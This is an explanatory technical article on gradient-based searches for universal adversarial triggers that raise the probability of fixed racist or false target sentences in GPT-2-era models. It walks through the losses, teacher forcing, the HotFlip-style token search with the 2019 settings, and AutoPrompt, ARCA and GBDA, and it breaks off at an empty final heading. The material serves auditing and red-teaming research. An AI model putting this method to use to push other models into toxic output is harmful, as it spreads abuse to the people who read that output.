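# Trigger search that maximizes the likelihood of fixed toxic sentences in GPT-2-era language models

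## Background: how GPT-2 writes text and what a trigger is

A universal adversarial trigger is a short string of tokens that pushes a language model towards one chosen kind of output, whatever text follows the string. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, reported one for GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI began releasing in February of that year. The trigger was six tokens long and read as nonsense, and GPT-2 wrote racist text after it. A search program found it by looking for the prefix that gave the highest probability to a small, fixed list of racist sentences.

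The researchers cared about racist output in general, but the program could only measure the probability of particular sentences, so the method uses that probability as a proxy. How good a proxy it is depends on how GPT-2 turns probabilities into text.

### Tokens and the probability of a sentence

GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced the model, used byte pair encoding to produce these tokens. A common word gets its own token, while a rare one is split into fragments, down to single bytes if necessary. The vocabulary's 50,257 tokens can encode any string, so GPT-2 can predict the next token even after gibberish.

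The model's prediction of the next token is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats.

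The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(y₁ … yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the text given to the model and y₁ … yₘ are the tokens of the sentence. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the natural logarithm of each probability, which turns the product into a sum. A token that is certain has a log-probability of zero, and less likely tokens have more negative log-probabilities.

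王川 (2023), in *GPT-probability of output Note*, reproduces an example from a widely used software library in which the smallest GPT-2 continues the words "Today is". The first four tokens come out like this:

| Token | Probability, given all the text before it | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | 24.33% | −1.414 |
| day | 7.36% | −2.609 |
| when | 13.40% | −2.010 |
| we | 15.58% | −1.859 |
| All four together | about 0.037% | −7.892 |

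Each of these four tokens was the most probable one at its step, but if the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of getting all four is only about one in 2,700. Adding the fifth token, "can", lowers the total to −10.400, or about one chance in 33,000. Any particular sentence is improbable, however natural it sounds. If a prefix raised the four-token total by 3, to −4.892, the phrase would be twenty times as likely but would still appear in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

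A program can score any sentence this way without having the model write it. The program feeds the sentence in and reads off the probability of each token in turn, which takes little compute.

### Choosing the next token

The decoding method is the rule for picking each token using the model's probabilities, and the same model can produce very different text under different methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same text every time from a given prompt. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

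Temperature and top-k sampling sit between these two. A temperature t divides the model's raw scores, u, before the program converts them into probabilities, so that token l gets probability exp(u_l / t) / Σ exp(u_j / t). A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. For the four words in the textbook example the rules work out as follows:

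| Next word | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 44% | 58% | 57% | 100% |
| the | 33% | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| your | 15% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| that | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text from the larger versions of GPT-2 was not the best text. Beam search, which keeps several partial continuations going and prefers the most probable, produced loops, partly because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. One continuation of a news story repeated the name of a Mexican university until the text ran out. Plain sampling instead drifted into incoherence, which Holtzman and colleagues blamed on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get picked fairly often.

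Top-k sampling cuts off that tail, but no single k suits every context. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of words would fit, and a large k includes bad candidates and raises their probability when only one or two would. Holtzman and colleagues instead proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9.

This matters for triggers because Wallace and colleagues generated their GPT-2 texts by top-k sampling with k = 10, which never picks a token ranked eleventh or lower. A sentence containing such a token cannot be generated word for word, even if the model gives the whole sentence a fairly high probability.

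### What GPT-2 learned from the web

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Radford and colleagues listed them at 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI later acknowledged an error in these counts, and the corrected figures are 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million. The 2019 trigger experiments use the old labels, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" are the same model. OpenAI at first held back the larger models for fear of misuse. It released the smallest in February 2019, the next in May and the third in August. The largest followed later, when OpenAI published its code and weights.

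GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues kept links with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, and ended up with slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text. They trained the model only to predict the next token in these documents. According to Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, no human labelled the text and much of it was unfiltered.

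That makes GPT-2 a base model, meaning it was trained only to continue text. Today's chat assistants start as base models and then get further training on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on when to decline. GPT-2 had no such further training. If the text so far looks like the first half of a hateful rant, the second half is the likely continuation, and an attacker has no refusal training to overcome. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it continues. A trigger probably exploits this tendency.

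GPT-2 can write toxic text without a trigger. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave the smallest version only its start-of-text marker and generated 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens. They scored the passages with Perspective API, an automatic detector whose score can be read as the probability that a text is toxic, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. A batch of 25 passages had a 33% chance of containing at least one that was toxic. If the passages are independent draws, this implies that roughly 1.6% of them were toxic. In a batch of 100, the most toxic passage scored 0.65 on average.

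The likely source is the training text. The same detector flagged 4.3% of the documents in it, although OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude some offensive Reddit communities. Gehman and colleagues also traced at least 40,000 documents to one forum that Reddit later quarantined. The detector is crude: it tends to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority group, and its ratings matched the researchers' own judgement on only 80 of 100 GPT-2 passages. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the detector would have to be much less accurate to put the basic finding in doubt.

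A trigger therefore only has to make GPT-2 often write a kind of text that it already writes occasionally.

### Triggers, and who wants one

A trigger is a short token sequence placed before a model's input to change what the model writes. As a harmless example, an attacker might want GPT-2 to write that the earth is flat. The attacker writes a fixed list of sentences, called the target set, which might include "the earth is flat" and "the globe is a hoax". The attacker then searches for a trigger that makes those sentences more probable.

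Tokens that work in front of one particular input, such as "My geography teacher told us", are a trigger for that input, while tokens that work in front of any input are a universal trigger. Wallace and colleagues write the trigger as t_adv and the user's text as t. The attacker wants the model to behave as the attacker intends on the combination (t_adv; t) for every t in some large body of inputs.

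The trigger search needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a score would change if each number inside the model changed slightly, so the search can use it to estimate which replacement tokens are worth trying. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so anyone with a suitable computer had this access.

A universal trigger is useful to attackers because they only have to find it once. Wallace and colleagues point out that whoever finds one can share it, and that others can then use it without any skill or access to the model's internals. A trigger found on one model often works on others, so an attacker can search on a private copy of one model and use the trigger on a closed one.

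An auditor, someone who checks a model for its makers or for the public, wants to know how badly the model can behave. OpenAI warned users of GPT-2 that its "worst case behaviors are not well-understood". Sampling from ordinary prompts could easily miss a rare input that makes the model produce a stream of abuse, whereas a search looks for such inputs directly. A universal trigger is also useful because it does not depend on any particular context, so it points to something general in what the model has learned.

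When a search finds nothing, the attacker tries something else, whereas the auditor would like to conclude that the model is safe. A failed search is weak evidence for that, because the program may have missed a trigger that exists. He and Glass (2018) checked for such misses in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* by also running their search on 500 harmless replies that their models were known to write, so a working input existed for each. On a set of technical-support dialogues, the search recovered an input for 65% of the replies with one model and 83% with another, which is good but still means it missed 35% and 17%.

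### From labels to sentences

Adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, spread from image recognition to language, where the early targets were mostly classifiers. A classifier gives each text one of a few labels, so the attacker has a clear aim, which is to make the model output the wrong label. Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding three words to the front of each one. Their attack on question-answering models had an aim that was almost as clear. They picked an answer in advance, "new york" for every "where" question, and counted a success only if the model gave exactly that answer.

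A text generator outputs a probability for each possible next token, but no measure of toxicity. A person or a separate detector judges toxicity afterwards, on the finished text. The attacker therefore needs a substitute objective that can be computed from the model itself. The obvious choice is the probability of a fixed toxic sentence, because both the probability and its gradient can be computed directly from the model.

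In 2018, a year before the GPT-2 trigger, He and Glass searched for inputs that would make fixed malicious replies likely in smaller models that respond to a line of dialogue. They wrote about 200 malicious replies, expanded the list to 1,000 with simple variations ("shut up" became "oh shut up"), and searched for a separate input for each one. On the technical-support dialogues, they found inputs that gave more than half of the malicious replies a higher average log-probability per word than real replies got in the test data. But none of the inputs they found made either model write any of those replies under greedy decoding.

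Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 and searched for a single trigger that would work on every input. A fluent model continues the user's text grammatically, so no trigger could make it write one specific sentence after every input. They instead aimed for output similar in content to a set of target texts. They first used a collection of racist tweets as targets, and later found that thirty racist statements they had written themselves, averaging about ten tokens each, worked about as well.

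Thirty sentences are far easier to work with than all possible racist text, let alone all toxic text, and the 2019 trigger did make GPT-2 produce racist output. But a search that targets those thirty sentences is not designed to find triggers for other kinds of abuse, which raises the question of what the chosen sentences leave out. The search also only raises the probability of the target sentences, while the harm comes from the text the model generates when sampled. A second question is therefore whether making the targets more likely leads to more toxic samples.

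## The objective: what the loss rewards

A trigger search compares many candidate triggers using a single number called the loss, and a lower loss means a better trigger. The search never checks what GPT-2 writes after a trigger, so its result depends heavily on how the researchers define the loss.

### From all racist text to thirty sentences

The ideal objective of Wallace and colleagues averages how likely the model is to write a racist output y after seeing the trigger followed by a user input t. The average is over the set Y of all racist outputs and the set T of all user inputs, and the best trigger is the one that maximizes it.

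Nobody can list either set, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A less obvious problem is that averaging over "all racist outputs" requires weights, which the phrase doesn't specify. A crude insult that thousands of people post every day could count the same as an elaborate racial theory that one person wrote once, or thousands of times as much. Any version of the objective that a computer can run has to set these weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

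Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets for Y and non-racist tweets for T. Common kinds of racist tweet usually appear more often in such a collection than rare kinds, so they get more weight. Wallace and colleagues later replaced the tweets with thirty hand-written statements, all weighted equally, and left out the user input, so that each target came directly after the trigger. They give no figures to show how similar the two versions' results were. In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) reused the method to look for triggers on topics such as vaccines and the shape of the earth. They count 32 statements in the 2019 list instead of thirty, which makes no difference to the method.

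The small list makes the search much simpler. Thirty statements of about ten tokens, each after a six-token trigger, come to roughly 480 tokens, so a program can score a trigger on all the targets at once. With two large collections of tweets, the program has to draw batches of pairs, and one trigger may score better than another only because it was scored on an easier batch.

Averaging over user inputs makes the search look for a universal trigger. Leaving out the input removes that average, so the search looks for a trigger that works when the target follows immediately. Whether the trigger still works with a user's text in between has to be tested afterwards. It plausibly often would, because the trigger can still influence the subject and tone, even though the user's text largely determines which words can come next grammatically and no trigger can change that much.

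Most later researchers also left user input out of the objective. The blog post *universal adversarial triggers* (2020), which describes a replication carried out in OpenAI's Scholars programme, starts from the simplified objective, and Heidenreich and Williams's formula has no user input either. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) kept the inputs in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*. They wanted triggers that would make GPT-2 write negatively about one group of people and positively about another, so the objective had to include the words that name the group. Each term in their sum pairs an input, such as "The man was described as", with a target, such as "a terrible person."

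### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing scores a sentence without having the model write it. The program computes the probability of each target token as if the model had already written the earlier ones. For the target "the earth is flat", it computes how likely "flat" is after "the earth is", even if the model would almost never begin with "the earth is" by itself.

Teacher forcing takes little compute and gives a score that changes smoothly with the numbers inside the model, so the program can compute the score's gradient. If the model wrote its own text, each token would be a discrete choice, and the gradient could not pass through it.

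Under teacher forcing, the sentence's probability is still the product of the token probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₘ. The individual probabilities contain more information than their product, and losses can combine them in very different ways.

### Two ways to add up the tokens

The usual loss for a target sentence is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens:

usual loss = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₘ

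The loss is the negative logarithm of the target sentence's probability, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, so minimizing it maximizes the target's likelihood. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) uses this loss, averaged over the tokens, to search for an input that would produce one malicious sentence. Sheng and colleagues wrote the same sum without the minus signs, to be maximized. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) also uses that form when it restates the 2019 objective for its own chatbot experiments.

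The loss that Wallace and colleagues printed in their paper is different. For each target, the trigger should minimize

printed loss = log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂) + … + log(1 − pₘ)

averaged over targets and user inputs. When any token becomes more likely, 1 − p shrinks and its logarithm falls, so the printed loss falls too. Both losses therefore push every target token's probability up, but they differ in how much they fall for a given improvement.

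To compare them fairly, consider the effect of a small change in log p, since the log-probability of the sentence is the sum of these terms. Call the log-probability u, so that p = eᵘ and dp/du = p. For the usual loss,

d(−log p)/du = −1

and for the printed loss,

d log(1 − p)/du = −p / (1 − p)

So the usual loss gives every token a weight of 1, while the printed loss gives it a weight of p/(1 − p), the odds that the model picks this token:

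| Probability of the token | Weight in the usual loss | Weight in the printed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 |

The two losses give a token equal weight when its probability is one half. Below that, the printed loss gives it less weight than the usual loss does, and at 1% it gives almost none. But unlikely tokens matter most, because they are the main reason a sentence is improbable and have the most room to improve. A token at 0.99, such as the last fragment of a rare word whose earlier fragments are already in place, often needs no improvement. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 makes the sentence only half a percent more likely but lowers the printed loss by 0.69. The same drop in the usual loss means the sentence has become twice as likely.

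Suppose a model samples a guess for each token of the target, given the correct tokens before it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that every guess is right, while the printed loss is the logarithm of the probability that every guess is wrong. The model can make the second probability tiny by assigning a probability near 1 to a single target token, even if it does so badly on the rest that it will almost never generate the sentence.

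### A four-token example

Suppose that after some trigger the four tokens of "the earth is flat" have these probabilities under teacher forcing:

| Token | the | earth | is | flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The product is 0.00005, so GPT-2 would write the sentence directly after the trigger in about one text out of 20,000. Suppose the search can change the trigger in one of two ways. One makes "the" twelve times as likely, at 0.12, and the other makes "flat" twelve times as likely, at 0.6. Each change leaves the other three probabilities the same. The table gives the losses and what GPT-2 would write, on average, in 100,000 texts under plain sampling.

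| | Original trigger | "the" raised to 0.12 | "flat" raised to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Usual loss | 9.90 | 7.42 | 7.42 |
| Printed loss | −0.98 | −1.10 | −1.84 |
| Texts that begin "the" | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Texts that begin "the earth is" | 100 | 1,200 | 100 |
| Texts that begin "the earth is flat" | 5 | 60 | 60 |

Both changes make the sentence twelve times as likely, so the usual loss is the same for both. The printed loss falls about seven times as far when "flat" becomes more likely as when "the" does, so a search using it would choose the new ending.

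In the guessing game, the original trigger leaves the model a 38% chance of getting all four tokens wrong. Raising the probability of "the" lowers this to 33%, and raising that of "flat" lowers it to 16%. A search could reduce the printed loss even further by leaving both tokens alone and raising "is" from 0.5 to 0.999. The printed loss would then fall to −7.19, although the sentence would be only about twice as likely as before.

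Only the change to "the" makes GPT-2 begin the sentence more often. After the change to "flat", GPT-2 still begins with "the earth is" in one text out of a thousand, and the improvement affects only that text. The drawback of teacher forcing for a trigger search is that the loss falls when later tokens become more likely after an opening that the model may never write. The usual loss falls by the same amount for equal improvements to the opening and the ending, which limits the problem but does not favour openings.

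Which change is better depends on what the attacker wants. Both give 60 exact hits in 100,000 texts, but the change to "the" also gives 1,140 texts that begin "the earth is" and continue some other way, perhaps with "a disc" or with "round". These extra texts are very useful to an attacker who wants any output about the earth, but may not help one who wants flat-earth claims, because "flat" is still an unlikely continuation of "the earth is".

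Top-k sampling with k = 10, which Wallace and colleagues used, sharpens the difference. A token with probability 0.12 is always among the top ten, because at most eight tokens can have a probability that high, but a token with probability 0.01 may well be excluded. If "the" ranks eleventh or lower after the trigger, GPT-2 will never begin the sentence, however likely the ending is. The last word, "flat", could also be excluded if its probability stays at 0.05.

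One remedy is to give more weight to the target's least likely token, which in the example above is "the". Using a later search method, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that this worked better than the usual loss, which weights all tokens equally, for making the model write an exact text under greedy decoding.

### Which loss the 2019 search used

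The printed formula, log(1 − p), is probably a slip. Wallace and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing the likelihood of the target texts, which means minimizing the usual loss, −log p, and their released code probably does that.

The code's description also suggests that the loss is cross-entropy. According to that description, reproduced in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, the attack on GPT-2 uses Hugging Face's version of the model. Hugging Face's language models have a built-in cross-entropy loss. According to an answer in the forum thread *Source and target vs input and labels for causal autoregressive language models*, the model computes this loss whenever a program supplies the correct tokens as labels, and it lines up each prediction with the token that follows. A programmer who wanted log(1 − p) would have to write extra code to replace the built-in loss. This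 evidence is indirect, but it fits the paper's stated aim.

Heidenreich and Williams nevertheless reprint the formula with log(1 − p), but without the user input, and they also copied the search settings of the 2019 attack. Their reprint is therefore weak evidence that anyone ever ran a search with this loss. A new program written from the formula alone would concentrate on tokens that are already likely.

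### What the loss leaves out

The usual loss has another interpretation, which shows more clearly what it does with a whole set of targets. Suppose the target set contains N sentences. Let q be the distribution that gives each of them probability 1/N and gives all other text zero. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes y directly after the trigger. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from q to P is

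KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / P(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It measures how far P is from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Texts outside the target set have q(y) = 0 and add nothing to the sum. For each target q(y) is 1/N, so the formula becomes

KL(q ‖ P) = (average of −log P(y) over the targets) − log N

The average on the right is the usual loss per sentence. The other term, log N, depends only on the length of the list. So the trigger with the lowest average loss is also the trigger that brings the model's distribution closest to q, in this particular sense of "close". (Many programs divide by the number of target tokens instead of the number of sentences, but for a fixed list that is also a constant and does not change which trigger wins.)

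KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average loss cannot fall below log N, which is 3.40 for thirty targets. Reaching that minimum would require a trigger after which GPT-2 wrote only those thirty sentences, each with a probability of one in thirty, and real triggers do not come close to this.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters. Because the formula averages over the targets, the loss becomes very large if the model neglects even one of them. Here is an example with two targets and two possible triggers:

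| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "the earth is flat" | 1% | 0.2% |
| Probability of "the globe is a hoax" | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Average usual loss | 6.91 | 6.21 |
| Chance of writing either target | 1.01% | 0.40% |

The search would select trigger B because it has the lower loss, even though GPT-2 produces either target two and a half times as often after trigger A. The loss averages the logarithms of the two targets' probabilities, so it depends on their product, while the chance of producing either target depends on their sum.

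This is a flaw if the goal is as many exact hits as possible, but it may well have been an advantage for Wallace and colleagues, who wanted output similar in content to the targets. A trigger that makes all thirty sentences slightly more likely is more likely to reflect something they share than one that makes a single sentence much more likely, which may exploit a quirk of that sentence's wording. The most obvious thing the thirty shared was racism, but they may also have shared traits such as being short and blunt, and the loss falls just as readily when a trigger makes the model's output short and blunt.

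The loss also does not depend on where the rest of the probability goes. After trigger B, GPT-2 writes something other than the two targets 99.6% of the time. The loss would be 6.21 whether that text was other flat-earth propaganda or cooking recipes.

With longer targets, nearly all the probability lies outside the list. Suppose each of a target's ten tokens has a probability of 10% under teacher forcing. The whole sentence then has a probability of one in ten billion, and thirty such targets have a combined probability of three in a billion. Even if a very good trigger doubled the probability of every token, making each sentence 1,024 times as likely, one of the thirty would appear in only about three texts out of a million. When GPT-2 writes a racist text after such a trigger, the text is therefore almost certainly not one of the targets. The attack works only if making the targets more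 likely also makes toxic text as a whole more likely, which the loss does not measure.

Reversing the KL divergence does not solve this, because every trigger would get the same infinite score. KL(P ‖ q) averages over what the model writes, so it does depend on text outside the list. But q gives all such text a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite if the model has any chance of writing an unlisted sentence, and GPT-2 always does. To use this direction, the attacker would need a q that gives a sensible probability to every possible text, and a list of thirty sentences does not provide one. A more modest option, used by Sheng and colleagues, is to add a second list of sentences the model should avoid and subtract their log-probability from the quantity to maximize.

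### No term for the trigger itself

The 2019 loss uses the trigger only as text the model conditions on. It does not measure whether the trigger makes sense, so the search is not penalized for choosing gibberish over readable words.

Researchers who want readable triggers have to add a term for readability. For some searches in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass added the average −log p of the input's own tokens, as measured by a language model, to the loss for the target sentence. Mehrabi and colleagues used a similar term in a version of the 2019 attack on DialoGPT, a conversational model built on GPT-2. They added the log-probability of the trigger tokens to the quantity the search maximizes, counting it once for every target sentence so that its relative weight would not shrink as the target list grew.

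The extra term made triggers much more readable, but still far less natural than ordinary conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is e raised to the average −log p per token and is lower for more natural text. Triggers from the original objective had an average perplexity of about ten million, measured with GPT-2. The extra term reduced this to about ten thousand, while ordinary DialoGPT conversation scored about 39.

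The extra term did not weaken the attack overall. According to two of the three automatic toxicity detectors that Mehrabi and colleagues used, it provoked toxic replies more often than the original objective did. According to the third, the original objective provoked them most often. They also noticed that the more fluent triggers tended to be more toxic themselves, which they believe is why those triggers worked so well. The added term does not refer to toxicity, so the more toxic triggers were a side effect of optimizing for more natural ones.

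## The search: how trigger tokens are chosen

The best trigger is the one with the lowest loss, but there are far too many triggers to score them all. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form about 1.6 × 10²⁸ six-token sequences. A program that scored a thousand triggers per second would need under a minute to score every one-token trigger, about a month for every two-token trigger, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ years for every six-token trigger.

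Wallace and colleagues therefore improved a trigger one token at a time. Trying every replacement would still be slow, because it would require scoring the target set 50,257 times for each position. Their search instead uses the gradient to pick 100 promising replacements and computes the loss only for those.

### One step of the search

GPT-2 starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that represents the token inside the model. Although tokens are discrete, the loss changes smoothly as an embedding changes, so the program can compute a gradient for each position in the trigger.

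Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this use of the gradient in *HotFlip*. They attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time, looking for the single change that would increase the loss most. For example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made a news classifier move a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology with 95% confidence. They estimated the effect of every possible change from one forward pass, which gives the loss, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient, so they didn't have to run the classifier separately for each change.

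For a trigger, let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, g the gradient of the loss at that position, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimate is

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes the loss changes at a constant rate from e to e′. Since e · g is the same for every replacement, the program can rank the whole vocabulary by e′ · g alone. Wallace and colleagues note that these dot products take less computation than one run of any model they attacked.

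One step of the GPT-2 search goes like this:

1. Run GPT-2 on the trigger followed by the targets, and compute the gradient of the loss at one trigger position.
2. Estimate the change in loss for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the 100 tokens with the lowest estimates.
4. Put each of the 100 into the trigger in turn and compute the true loss.
5. Keep the trigger with the lowest true loss and move one position to the right.

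After the last position, the program returns to the first and repeats the process until the trigger stops changing. One pass over six positions computes the true loss 600 times, compared with about 300,000 times if it tried every vocabulary token at each position.

### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. The trigger is one token long, it is currently "a", and the target is "the earth is flat". Suppose also that the loss depends on the trigger's embedding (x, y) in this way:

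loss = 10 − 4x − 2y + 2x²

No real model has such a simple loss, but the formula makes the numbers easy to check. The token "a" has the embedding (0, 0), so the loss starts at 10 and the gradient is (−4, −2).

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| planet | (2, 0) | −8 | 0 | 10 |
| map | (1, 1) | −6 | −4 | 6 |
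| myth | (0, 2.5) | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| soup | (−1, 0.5) | +3 | +5 | 15 |

The estimate ranks "planet" first, but switching to it would leave the loss unchanged. As x grows from 0, the loss falls to its minimum at x = 1, then rises back to its starting value at x = 2. The estimate misses this rise because the gradient at "a" gives only the slope at x = 0.

If the search keeps two candidates, it computes the true loss for "planet" and "map" and chooses "map", which makes the target about 55 times as likely as before. The true loss corrects the misranking of these two tokens, but the search still misses the best token, "myth", which ranked third and was never tested. The search would have found "myth" if it had kept three candidates.

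The search may replace "map" with a better token if it visits this position again. The gradient at "map" is (0, −2), and the new estimates rank "myth" first, so the next visit would lower the loss to 5. In a longer trigger, the neighbouring tokens may have changed by then, and "myth" may no longer be the best choice.

When Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that classifies film reviews, testing several candidate tokens per position worked much better than using only the top-ranked one.

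### The settings for GPT-2

For GPT-2, the search started from "a a a a a a" and used 100 candidates with a beam size of 1. The beam size is the number of triggers the program carries from one position to the next. With a beam size of 1, it keeps only the current best, so it can't accept a slightly worse token now to get a better combination later. Wallace and colleagues used a beam size of 5 against question-answering models, where it helped considerably, but a larger beam made little or no difference for classifiers. They kept all these settings small because they had few graphics processors, and they suspected that larger values would give better results.

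They also tried other starting points, which gave similar results. Random restarts all ended with a similar loss, so they concluded that many effective triggers exist. That is plausible, but the similar losses do not show that the runs came close to the best possible trigger, because every run used the same method. A method that changes one token at a time can get stuck when an improvement requires changing two tokens together.

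GPT-2's tokenizer can also change a trigger after the search has chosen it. The search works with a list of tokens, but an attacker normally sends the model text, which the tokenizer splits by its own rules. Suppose the search puts "ear" next to "th". Together they spell "earth", and if the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the tokenizer will produce that one instead. The model then receives a shorter trigger than the one the search scored. To avoid this, Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger to text and tokenized it again after each replacement. They found that the problem rarely affected the search, since their triggers were only three to six tokens long.

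### AutoPrompt

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted the 2019 search to test what language models have learned. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models and so fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. To test whether such a model can classify a film review as positive or negative, AutoPrompt places a few trigger tokens and a blank after the review. It then searches for trigger tokens that lead the model to fill the blank with one set of words after positive reviews and another set after negative ones.

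The same trigger tokens follow every review, so they are a universal trigger with a harmless purpose. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with these tokens and 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The search did not change the model's weights, and Shin and colleagues took the result as evidence that RoBERTa had learned about sentiment from its original training.

AutoPrompt chooses tokens in almost the same way as the 2019 search. It ranks the vocabulary by the dot product of each token's embedding with a gradient, keeps the best k tokens (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), and runs the model on each to get the exact probability. Because it maximizes a likelihood instead of minimizing a loss, it keeps the tokens with the highest dot products rather than the lowest.

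AutoPrompt's main addition is a safeguard against choosing tokens that score well by chance. It picks candidates using one batch of examples and compares them on another, so a token that happens to suit the first batch gains no advantage. After each round it scores the prompt on examples that the search has not used, and at the end it returns the best prompt from any round. The simplified GPT-2 search scores every trigger on the same thirty sentences, so it doesn't check whether the trigger also raises the probability of other racist sentences.

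Shin and colleagues pointed out that the method extends easily to models that generate text from left to right, as long as the word to predict comes at the end. They did not look for toxic text themselves, but other researchers later used the method on such models with toxic targets.

### ARCA and GBDA

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) compared their own method, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), with AutoPrompt. Like AutoPrompt, ARCA changes one token at a time and checks a shortlist exactly, but it makes the shortlist differently.

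The 2019 search and AutoPrompt take the gradient at the current token, and the estimate gets worse for tokens whose embeddings are far away. ARCA instead puts k random tokens into the position, one after another, and computes the gradient for each. The score of a candidate token v is its average dot product with these gradients:

score(v) = (e_v · g₁ + e_v · g₂ + … + e_v · g_k) / k

Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens and a shortlist of 32. They conjecture that averaging over the random tokens makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary. Averaging adds little time because the program can compute all the gradients together.

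In the toy example, averaging the gradient over all five tokens gives (−2.4, −2). The scores are then −5.0 for "myth", −4.8 for "planet" and −4.4 for "map". A shortlist of two now includes the best token, although "planet" still ranks higher than it should. ARCA can also change the target text during the search, but this ability is irrelevant when the target is fixed.

The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), adjusts token probabilities during the search instead of swapping tokens. It assigns each trigger position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a six-token trigger for GPT-2 would need a table of about 300,000 numbers. At each position, the model receives a mixture of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Because these mixtures can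 change gradually, ordinary gradient descent can adjust all the positions at once.

GBDA makes the mixtures resemble real tokens with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the table at each step and uses a temperature to push most of the weight onto one token. After the optimization, the program draws actual tokens from the probabilities and tests whether they work.

Texts sampled from the optimized mixture may not work, because a mixture of tokens can have a lower loss than any of those tokens alone. In the toy example, "a" and "planet" each have a loss of 10, but an equal mixture of the two has the embedding (1, 0) and a loss of 8. No real token has that embedding. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that a sampled text can fail even when the optimization has succeeded, and their program kept drawing samples until one worked or it reached a limit.

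This was good enough for the classifiers GBDA was built to attack. GBDA reduced the accuracy of a GPT-2-based news classifier from 94.8% to 6.6%. However, far fewer texts will make a model write one particular sentence than will make a classifier produce a wrong label.

### A test on fixed toxic comments

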